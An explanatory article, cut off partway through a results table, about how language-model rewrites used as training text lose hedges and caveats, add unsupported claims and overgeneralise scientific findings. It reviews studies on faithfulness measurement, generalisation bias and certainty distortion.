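# When language models train on their own summaries: lost caveats, invented claims and majority bias

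## How a model's summaries become training text, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text. For years nearly all of it was organic data, which is text that people wrote. A growing part is now synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote, and some of that consists of rewrites. A rewrite is any model-written version of an existing source, such as a summary, a paraphrase, a set of questions and answers, or a list of implications. Rewrites can drop a "may", the note that a study covered only one hospital, or the minority opinion in a public consultation. Sometimes they add a claim that has no basis in the source. A person who reads such a summary can check it against the source, but a model may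 be trained on the summary without the source.

### How a model learns from text

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. For a text made up of the tokens x₁ to x_T, the usual measure of error, called the loss, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A high probability means a small loss. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and over many batches the model learns to predict text like the text it trained on.

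This formula has no term for whether the text is true or matches a source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that most summarisation systems learned to maximise the likelihood of a reference summary word by word, which does not necessarily reward a summary for sticking to its document. The same is true of a model that trains on summaries. If the text reads "the drug reduced pain", the update makes "reduced" more probable at that position, regardless of what the trial found.

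Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. It starts from random weights and uses a broad mixture of text, mostly from the web, that can reach trillions of tokens. Continued pretraining trains the finished model further in the same way on additional text, such as a hospital's guidelines or the recent literature of one science. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples that developers pick for a particular purpose, such as following instructions or answering questions about a single document. The stages are not sharply separated. All three can use the loss above, and they differ mainly in the amount of text, how developers chose it and the state of the weights at the start. Fine-tuning is part of what developers call post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international report of that name, describes work on improving models as increasingly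 concentrated in post-training.

### Three routes into the training data

A model's summaries become training text most directly when the model updates itself on its own notes. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built such a system, SEAL, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. It reads a passage, lists implications of it, fine-tunes on the list, and then answers questions without the passage in view. They call the training material that the model writes for its own update a self-edit. During training, the model is rewarded for correct answers, whether or not its notes were faithful to the passage.

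A developer can also have a model rewrite a whole corpus before pretraining begins. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two typical instructions, one to rewrite a web page in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's and the other to turn it into a question-and-answer conversation. Developers do this because the supply of usable web text is no longer growing as fast as they would like, and rewriting lets them get more training text from what exists. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) turned web pages into a set of 486 billion tokens called FinePhrase. The older instructions they compared included "Summarize", which asks for a standalone summary, and "Distill", which asks for a condensed version with the essential information. They judged each method by how well a model trained on its output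 scored on 12 benchmarks.

The last route can happen without anyone planning it, when people publish text that a model wrote, crawlers collect it, and a later model trains on the crawl. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such text is, using 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training sets draw on. In August 2026, about 24% of the pages contained text a model had generated or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

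Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports a much lower figure, around 10% for July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew ran a single detector on 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT, it found signs of AI authorship in more than a third. The gap between the two estimates is probably due to method, since Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for both false alarms and misses. Pew's restriction to English cannot explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common on English pages than on others.

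Neither number measures the share of rewrites in any training set, because plenty of AI text on the web isn't a summary of anything, and developers filter a crawl before they use it. The filtering may matter a good deal, because AI text was most common on the least-connected sites (27.5% of pages) and least common on the most central ones (11.6%).

### Three steps, and why they need separate evidence

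Whichever route the text takes, the loop has the same three steps.

- **Source to summary.** A model writes a rewrite. A comparison of the two texts shows any distortion.
- **Summary to trained model.** The rewrite changes a model's weights. To find out what the model took from it, researchers have to test the model.
- **One generation to the next.** The trained model writes text for its successor, and so on down a lineage. Errors could pile up over the rounds, level off or wash out. Model collapse, a loss of quality or variety that usually hits rare content first, is a finding about this step.

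A result about one step of the loop may not hold for the whole loop. Niklaus and colleagues had two small models turn web pages into maths problems with worked solutions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, every text by Qwen 3 had a distinct problem and solution, whereas only 68% of those by SmolLM2 had a complete solution. Qwen 3's texts looked better, but the models trained on SmolLM2's texts scored higher. The researchers attribute this to variety, since 115 of the Qwen 3 texts opened with identical words, while no opening in the SmolLM2 texts occurred more than three times. *BeyondWeb* (2025) similarly reports, on a larger scale, that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of the training data it produced.

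These results concern benchmark scores, not faithfulness, so they do not show that distorted summaries are harmless. A model can do well on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics even if it has lost every caveat, because those tests do not measure whether caveats are kept. The results do show that a text's appearance is a poor guide to its effect.

Some evidence is clearly about the step from source to summary. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model's rewrites were faithful 34.8% of the time before it was trained with a reward for faithfulness and 96.1% afterward. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) traces the loss of hedges to the step where a model consolidates its notes into a stored memory, which changes no weights.

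### Faithful and factual

A rewrite is faithful if its claims match the source's in content, strength and scope. It is factual if its claims are true of the world. If an article places the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, a summary that does the same is faithful but not factual. Maynez and colleagues used a BBC article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and one system's summary of it mentioned "the 2016 London mayoral election". The year was factual but not faithful, because it was correct but appeared nowhere in the article.

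People disagree about whether such additions matter. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them when they were true and improved the summary, since human writers also draw on what they know. That seems reasonable for summaries meant for readers, but it is riskier for training text, because true and false additions look alike and the only source for either is the memory of the model that wrote it.

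The same study distinguished two kinds of hallucination, and the distinction is still in use. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. The article about the candidates mentioned Sadiq Khan and the office of mayor, and one system combined them into "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which the article did not support. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from elsewhere, like the "Nigel" in another system's "Nigel Goldsmith". Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 articles by four systems and found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of each system's summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The journalists' own summaries contained hallucinations at a similar rate (77%), because they were the introductions to BBC articles, and such introductions, which the systems had also learned from, often contain facts that the rest of the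 article leaves out.

Those percentages are out of date. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found about 6% of sentences unfaithful in summaries by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 32% in those by the much smaller Qwen3-8B. These rates are per sentence, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The summaries in that study were about five sentences long. If errors occurred independently at a rate of 6%, roughly 27% of summaries (1 − 0.94⁵) would contain at least one.

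### One finding, rewritten four ways

The following finding is invented. It contains a hedge, a limit on the sample and a result that goes against the rest:

> A 20-minute nap during the night shift may reduce medication errors, according to a trial with 84 nurses at one hospital. Errors fell on three wards and did not change on the fourth.

Each rewrite below, also invented, has one fault.

| Failure | Rewrite | Change |
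|---|---|---|
| Lost hedge | A 20-minute nap during the night shift reduces medication errors, according to a trial with 84 nurses, all from one hospital. Errors fell on three wards and did not change on the fourth. | "May reduce" has become "reduces". |
| Lost caveat | A 20-minute nap during the night shift may reduce medication errors, according to a trial with nurses. Errors fell on three wards and did not change on the fourth. | The size of the sample and the single hospital are missing. |
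| Unsupported addition | A 20-minute nap during the night shift may reduce medication errors by restoring concentration, according to a trial with 84 nurses, all from one hospital. Errors fell on three wards and did not change on the fourth. | The source gives no mechanism. |
| Dropped minority view | A 20-minute nap during the night shift may reduce medication errors, according to a trial with 84 nurses, all from one hospital. Errors fell on three wards. | The fourth ward is missing. In a summary of opinions, this would be the dissenting participants. |

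The claim about restored concentration is the only clear extrinsic hallucination. "Reduces" is closer to an intrinsic one, since it misstates something in the source. The rewrite that omits the fourth ward contains no hallucination, because Maynez and colleagues defined a hallucination as a stretch of the summary that the document does not support, and the source supports every word of this rewrite. Real summaries can combine faults. "Night-shift naps cut medication errors by restoring concentration" reads better than the original but has all four.

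### How researchers measure faithfulness

The oldest way to check a summary is to have people read it alongside the source and decide whether the source supports it. Most benchmarks count a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported, but many record only a single verdict per summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this strict rule. They had five language models label each sentence, then compared the human verdicts with the lowest sentence label (the strict rule) and with the average. The human verdicts tracked the average more closely for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two, which suggests that people tend to pass a summary that is mostly right.

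Since the models make mistakes too, the researchers also checked by hand a sample of sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that annotators had passed. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, but it shows annotators missing real errors, which is a concern for training data, where the typical problem is one bad sentence in an otherwise sound summary.

Annotators also disagree about how much outside knowledge a summary may use. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears "a green jacket", and a summary in which he wins the Masters Tournament. Annotators would see this as a paraphrase or an invention depending on whether they follow golf. About 9% of the sentences in their data were of this sort.

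Entailment models replace the annotator with a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, which is moderate at best, but standard measures of word overlap stayed below 0.2. The main weakness is that the classifier checks only whether the summary follows from the source, not whether it covers the source. Maynez and colleagues noted that a summary gets a perfect score if it copies the first sentence of its source and ignores the rest. The nap summary without the fourth ward would too. Entailment methods can also be inaccurate on newer data. In tests by Ding and colleagues, one such method, InFusE, reached a balanced accuracy of 46.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

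The third option is to give a language model the source and a sentence and ask it to judge whether the source supports the sentence. This is cheap enough to run over a large corpus, and it did best in those same tests, but it still misses many unfaithful sentences. GPT-5 caught 71% of them, so a developer who had used it to filter rewrites at that rate would have let the other 29% into the training set. About 30% of the sentences it flagged were in fact faithful. DeepSeek-V3 was right about 90% of the sentences it flagged but caught only 21% of the unfaithful ones. Zhang and colleagues, who used smaller open models, found that the judges disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the model and the benchmark. Newer models may well do better.

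## Summaries of scientific papers that claim more than the papers do

A summary of a paper can report every number correctly and still apply the finding to more people, a longer period or more situations than the researchers studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often this happens. They had ten models write 4,900 summaries and compared their conclusions with those of the original texts. They did not train a model on the summaries, so their evidence covers only the step from source to summary.

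Most of the summaries (4,300) were of 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee collected, half from four leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet* and *The BMJ*, and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summaries were of 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. Each article also had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians, so Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models with people.

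The four older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2, all in wide use when the project began in January 2024. The six newer ones, which the researchers tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked only for a summary. A "systematic" prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", advice that had improved accuracy in earlier research. An "accuracy" prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The researchers used all three prompts with only some of the models.

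### The three shifts

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text's conclusion as generalised if it made a generic claim, a present-tense claim or a recommendation, and as restricted otherwise.

A generic claim is a present-tense statement about a whole category, without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, was better than placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two once-weekly doses. LLaMA 3.3's summary turned this into a generic claim, calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

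A small change from past to present tense can broaden a paper's claim. A paper on a coffee trial reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in its summary that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The present tense implies that the result holds for coffee drinkers in general, not just for the trial's participants.

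The third shift is from description to advice. Another abstract included the claim that its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2 wrote that those communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs".

Two researchers coded every text using criteria they had registered in advance. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 as a check. Agreement between coders (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so Peters and Chin-Yee applied their criteria consistently.

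### How often the models overgeneralised

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts had one. A dash means the table of results has no figure for that combination.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
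| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. This range comes from subtracting the 20 abstracts from these counts. The 26% is for DeepSeek with the simple prompt (46 − 20), and the 73% is for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt (93 − 20).

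Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that received the prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly doubled the odds overall (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a possible parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to. They tested only one wording of the prompt. Findings on prompting, temperature (the setting for randomness) and model size conflict across studies, as the next section describes.

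The newer models mostly did worse than the older ones. LLaMA's count rose from 51 to 89, and this is the cleanest comparison because the researchers ran both versions the same way. The GPT models are harder to compare because the figures for the older ones come from a programming interface and those for the newer ones come from the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI does not disclose the settings. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, but did not test, that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during fine-tuning.

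Claude did best. Claude 2's summaries had one fewer generalised conclusion than the abstracts themselves, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference from the abstracts for any of the three Claude models or for GPT-3.5 Turbo. I am less sure about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries had twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee list ChatGPT-4.5 among six models that overgeneralise, but not Claude 3.7, although ChatGPT-4.5 overgeneralised in only one more summary (41 against 40). The p-values were 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 0.064 for Claude 3.7, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. In their methods section, they set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis, which would remove ChatGPT-4.5 from the list too.

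The comparison with human writers used the 100 full-length articles. Expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch* did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so five times the odds does not mean five times as likely. If 40 of 100 human summaries had a generalised conclusion, the odds would be 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 4.85 gives 3.23, which corresponds to about 76 summaries in 100, or nearly twice as many.

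The figure also combines results from very different systems. GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through the API, had about twice the experts' odds, and DeepSeek had about 29 times. No Claude model was included in this comparison. The experts don't represent all human writers, since they write for other clinicians, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that a university press office may have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

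### How much of this is grammar

The coding depends heavily on verb tense. For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee published a breakdown by type of shift for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that generalised a restricted conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense (41 of each for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt). This makes sense because a generic claim is in the present tense by definition. The matching numbers also mean that the overall count is close to a count of tense changes.

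Some of those changes look harmless. In one published example, DeepSeek summarized a study on weight-loss surgery and cancer. The summary kept the population (adults with obesity) and the comparison with patients who had no surgery, and mainly changed "was associated" to "is associated".

The measured effect depends on the choice of journals. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had generalised conclusions, including 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. For those 100 abstracts, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and 83 of LLaMA 2's had generalised conclusions, so there was almost no net increase. Nearly all of the measured effect therefore comes from the medical abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense. The results for the newer models come only from medical texts.

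The same coding can miss serious losses. The invented nap study in the previous section already states its conclusion in the present tense ("may reduce medication errors"), so the coding would classify it as generalised from the start. A summary could leave out that the study covered 84 nurses at a single hospital and still receive the same classification.

### How readers take a generic claim

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a generic sentence can be a fair simplification, and they did not judge whether the evidence in each paper justified a broader claim. But readers can take a generic to mean more than its writer needed to show. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes earlier experiments with an invented animal, the lorch. People often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them, but people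 who were told the sentence inferred that over 90% of lorches had them.

Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults health headlines in three forms: the present tense ("Exercise helps teens quit smoking"), the past tense ("Exercise helped teens…") and the present tense with "some" ("Exercise helps some teens…"). Readers estimated that 54% of the relevant group would benefit when the headline used the present tense, 55% when it used the past tense and 50% when it included "some". The difference between the two tenses was not significant, and "some" lowered the estimates by only about four points.

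In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research conclusions, each in a generic, past-tense or hedged form. They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. One five-point scale measured how widely raters thought a finding applied, from only the people studied to all people.

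On that scale, biomedical researchers rated generic conclusions 0.48 points lower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them 0.32 lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than the laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 higher. Scientists may therefore mean a generic conclusion more narrowly than the public or a model will interpret it.

Across all groups, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones, unlike in Clelland and Haigh's experiment. Peters and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own study included experts. Laypeople still thought past-tense findings applied much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and Peters and colleagues concluded that the past tense may not reliably prevent overgeneralisation. This weakens the case for one remedy in the 2025 study, that developers add hidden instructions forcing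 summaries into the past tense. Such instructions would lower the count of overgeneralisations almost automatically, even if readers understood the findings no better.

The participants also chose the best wording for a finding with a medium-sized effect. Among people who gave a preference, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 26 of 50 runs, and DeepSeek in 2. These answers are indirect evidence about summaries, because the wording a model chooses when asked may differ from the wording it uses in summaries. Also, 50 runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 independent people.

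### What a summary is for

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee's standard is too narrow. He says that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, that authors routinely go further in their discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. In his view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely models keep to a text's wording and could not separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

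He is right that the count alone cannot separate them, but some of the examples are hard to defend as interpretation. Nothing in the dulaglutide paper's conclusion supports the word "safe", and a clinician would want to know that the trial lasted only 26 weeks.

The objection is also weaker when the summary becomes training text. The sentence "dulaglutide is effective in young people with type 2 diabetes" could come from a trial that lasted 26 weeks or ten years, and a model trained only on the summary cannot recover the population, dose or duration that the summary left out. This is an inference from how training works, not a result of the study. It also assumes that the missing details appear nowhere else in the training data, which is probably false for a trial in a leading journal but may be true for an obscure paper or an internal hospital report.

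For training text, then, it would be more useful to count how many of these details survive than to count changes of tense.

In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may pick up the habit of making broad claims from the texts they train on. Scientists often make such claims themselves. Clelland and Haigh cite a survey of research papers in which almost 90% had a generic in the title, highlights or abstract. If Chin-Yee is right, training on summaries with even more generics could strengthen the habit in the next model, though this is also untested.

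### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have superseded all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of how research on generative AI ages, already cites GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5. No replication on 2026 models seems to exist yet. Grawitch tried the three prompts on a single article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The generalisations did not reliably appear, but he calls this result anecdotal.

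Two other studies reported more favourable results, although neither measured scope in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered set questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano produced seven. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also omitted the most information, and a summary can lose the limits of a finding through omission.

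For *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark of scientific summaries, two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of what a paper contributed. They judged 91.7% fully supported, 8.3% partly supported and none unsupported. If they noticed a statement that generalized a finding beyond the study's participants, they probably rated it partly supported.

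## How rewriting turns "may" into "is"

A rewrite can keep a study's population, dose and duration and still sound more certain than the source. One chest X-ray report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as a possible explanation for the extra space behind a patient's breastbone. When the small model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the sentence, it said COPD was the cause. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this example and measures how often language models change the certainty of what they rewrite. The study did not train any models on the rewritten text, so its evidence covers only the step from source to summary, including when a model repeats that step on its own output.

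### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source x_o and a model's rewrite x_M, the change is

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which the two texts make the same claim but δ is not zero. A lost "may" and an added "may" both count, whether or not the claim is true. The share splits into increases and decreases in certainty.

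Nobody can observe c(x) directly. Earlier researchers trained classifiers to score each text separately, but the scores bunch together near the top of the scale. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence beginning "These findings suggested" and 0.999 to a version with "strongly support".

Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts. They were labelled Text A and Text B, with no indication of which was the source. The model reasoned about the wording and then picked one of five verdicts: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B. Because models can favour a text for its position, the researchers then swapped the order and asked again. If both verdicts favoured the same text but differed in strength, the weaker one counted. If they contradicted each other, the pair went into a separate "inconsistent" group. In the tasks with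 scientific text, between 7% and 18% of pairs were inconsistent, depending on the model and the task.

To check the judge against people, the researchers collected ratings of 240 pairs from 129 American adults with university degrees. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), even though participants had to match the majority on at least four of five practice examples to take part. The judge's verdicts correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a single annotator's ratings against the average of the others. The judge is at least as good a guide to the group's opinion as one typical person, but the annotators often disagreed about which text sounded more certain. They compared scientific findings, so this check does not cover the radiology sentences.

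An earlier test with a simpler prompt suggests that some of the distortions the judge counts are noise. The researchers had models write versions of scientific sentences with lower, higher or equal certainty. On 100 pairs of each kind, the judge identified 99 of the weakened versions and 91 of the strengthened ones, but rated only 62 of the equal pairs as equal. It rated nine of the other rewrites as more certain and four as less certain, and gave contradictory answers on the remaining 25. Some of these pairs may really have differed a little, since the three researchers who checked a sample by hand also agreed poorly on the equal pairs.

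### Results for single sentences

The scientific texts were 397 one-sentence findings from papers in fields such as biology and psychology. Models either paraphrased each finding or rewrote it in one sentence as a *New York Times* journalist would. The medical texts were 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital, which models paraphrased or simplified for a patient. The researchers chose half of these sentences because they expressed uncertainty, so the results may not carry over to ordinary radiology reports, which are mostly descriptive.

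The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

| Task | GPT-5.4 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific paraphrase | 37.5 | 48.1 | 60.2 | 43.1 | 64.0 |
| News rewrite | 44.3 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 57.7 | 69.3 |
| Radiology paraphrase | 25.8 | 29.1 | 24.3 | 31.1 | 38.3 |
| Radiology simplification | 12.5 | 20.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 26.0 |
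| Average | 30.0 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 49.4 |

Most of these changes are slight. If only the "clearly" verdicts count, the distortion rate in the news task falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. One of the older classifiers, used as a second measure, flagged distortion in 29% to 42% of the same five models' news rewrites. The 75% figure is therefore the top of a range that depends heavily on how small a change counts as distortion.

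The direction of the changes is more robust. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both scientific and medical text. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced on scientific text (19.0% up and 21.9% down for GPT-5.4 nano). On radiology text, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it in 19.9% of sentences and raised it in 12.3%. Under the strict count for news rewrites, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

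Much of the shift toward greater certainty in scientific text comes from the news task. Averaged over the five models, news rewrites expressed more certainty than the source in 39.7% of cases and less in 24.6%. Plain paraphrases were nearly balanced, at 26.7% and 23.9%. (The paper gives a ratio of increases to decreases of 1.4 for paraphrasing, apparently because it averages the models' separate ratios.) The difference matters for training data because models are more likely to be told to paraphrase a text than to rewrite it as a news story.

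Hedged sentences changed the most. The researchers compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, and the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Some movement toward the middle is inevitable, because a sentence that is already certain can't become much more certain. But the two quarters are the same size, so this effect alone should not produce more increases than decreases.

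Claude Haiku 4.5 removed hedges from some findings. One finding was that the influence of peers and of a medical specialty's culture "appears to be" a factor in antibiotic decisions, and the model wrote that prescribing "is heavily influenced" by them. It also changed a conclusion that vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" to say that they "significantly reduced" abdominal fat. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite strengthened a claim that had no hedge by replacing "We show" with "Our analysis proves". Both models raised the certainty of about 20% of the findings in the top quarter.

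Shortening explains some of this, because hedges take up words and a model that cuts a sentence may cut them first. Shorter rewrites were more likely to express more certainty than their source. But the news task still raised certainty more than paraphrasing did after the researchers adjusted for length and similarity of meaning. Several models raised certainty in roughly half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

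### Journalists and whole documents

The dataset pairs each scientific finding with a sentence from a real news story about it, so the researchers could also run their judge on human writing. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of those sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites. Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had other information, other goals and no instruction to convert a single sentence. The selection may also favour the journalists. The dataset's creators had people rate how closely each news sentence matched its finding, and the researchers kept only pairs that scored at least 4 out of 5. This could have removed news sentences that differed greatly from the finding, while the models' rewrites were not filtered in this way.

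Training text usually consists of longer passages, where a model can drop or merge claims as well as reword them. The researchers therefore had models paraphrase 500 abstracts or summarise each in one sentence. The abstracts dated from 2020, so people very likely wrote them. The judge matched claims in the rewrite with claims in the abstract, then compared how certain the two claims in each pair were.

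Between 15.0% and 24.8% of matched claims changed in certainty, a smaller share than for single sentences. Increases outnumbered decreases for every model, by ratios ranging from 3.1 to 1 for GPT-5.4 nano to 11.3 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In full radiology findings, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty, and Llama 3.3 again lowered certainty slightly more often than it raised it.

If these results hold up, the one-sided shift in abstracts is a bigger concern for training data than the higher but more balanced rates for single sentences. The abstract results are less secure, though, because nobody has checked the matching procedure against human judgements. The researchers tested the medical version on 160 constructed pairs, but they also used those pairs to refine the prompt, and they had no equivalent set for abstracts. The measure also leaves out claims missing from the rewrite.

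### Five paraphrases in a row

To find out whether the changes accumulate, the researchers had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, and so on for five rounds. They compared every version with the original source.

In scientific text, nearly all the change came in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. In radiology text, the share of sentences with raised certainty kept rising through the fifth round, while the share with lowered certainty stayed flat. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share with raised certainty went from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. In one chain, a series of small changes turned a possibility into a diagnosis. The chain began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). The wording changed to "may be present" in the next version and "are present" in a later one.

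The share of inflated sentences doubled from 20% after one round to 40% after five, which is slower than a simple model would predict. If every sentence had a 20% risk of inflation in each round, independently of the other rounds, and inflated sentences never went back, the share still intact after five rounds would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and about 67% would be inflated. The observed 40% corresponds to a much lower risk after the first round, with only about 7% of the remaining intact sentences changing each time.

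The gap may arise because the risk varies from sentence to sentence. The most vulnerable sentences tend to change early, while one like "The right lung is clear" contains almost nothing to strengthen, however often a model paraphrases it. Reversals probably do not explain the gap, since radiology sentences that had become surer than the source rarely returned to its level.

The researchers suggest, but do not claim, that radiology text keeps changing because it has more hedges to lose. They counted 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words in the radiology sentences and 1.54 in the scientific findings. Part of this difference arises because they picked half the radiology sentences for their uncertainty.

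No model's weights changed during these chains, so they are more like a system that repeatedly condenses its own notes than a series of models in which each also trains on the previous one's text. A developer who rewrites a corpus once would face only the risk from the first round.

### Larger models, lower temperature and better instructions

The researchers used two of the tasks to test whether a bigger model would avoid the problem. The results below are percentages of rewrites.

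| Model | Radiology paraphrase: changed | Radiology paraphrase: surer | News: changed | News: surer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8 | 20.8 | 44.3 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.1 | 9.8 | 39.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | 16.2 | 46.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1 | 19.9 | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 11.4 | 66.8 | 40.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4 | 17.4 | 55.7 | 31.7 |
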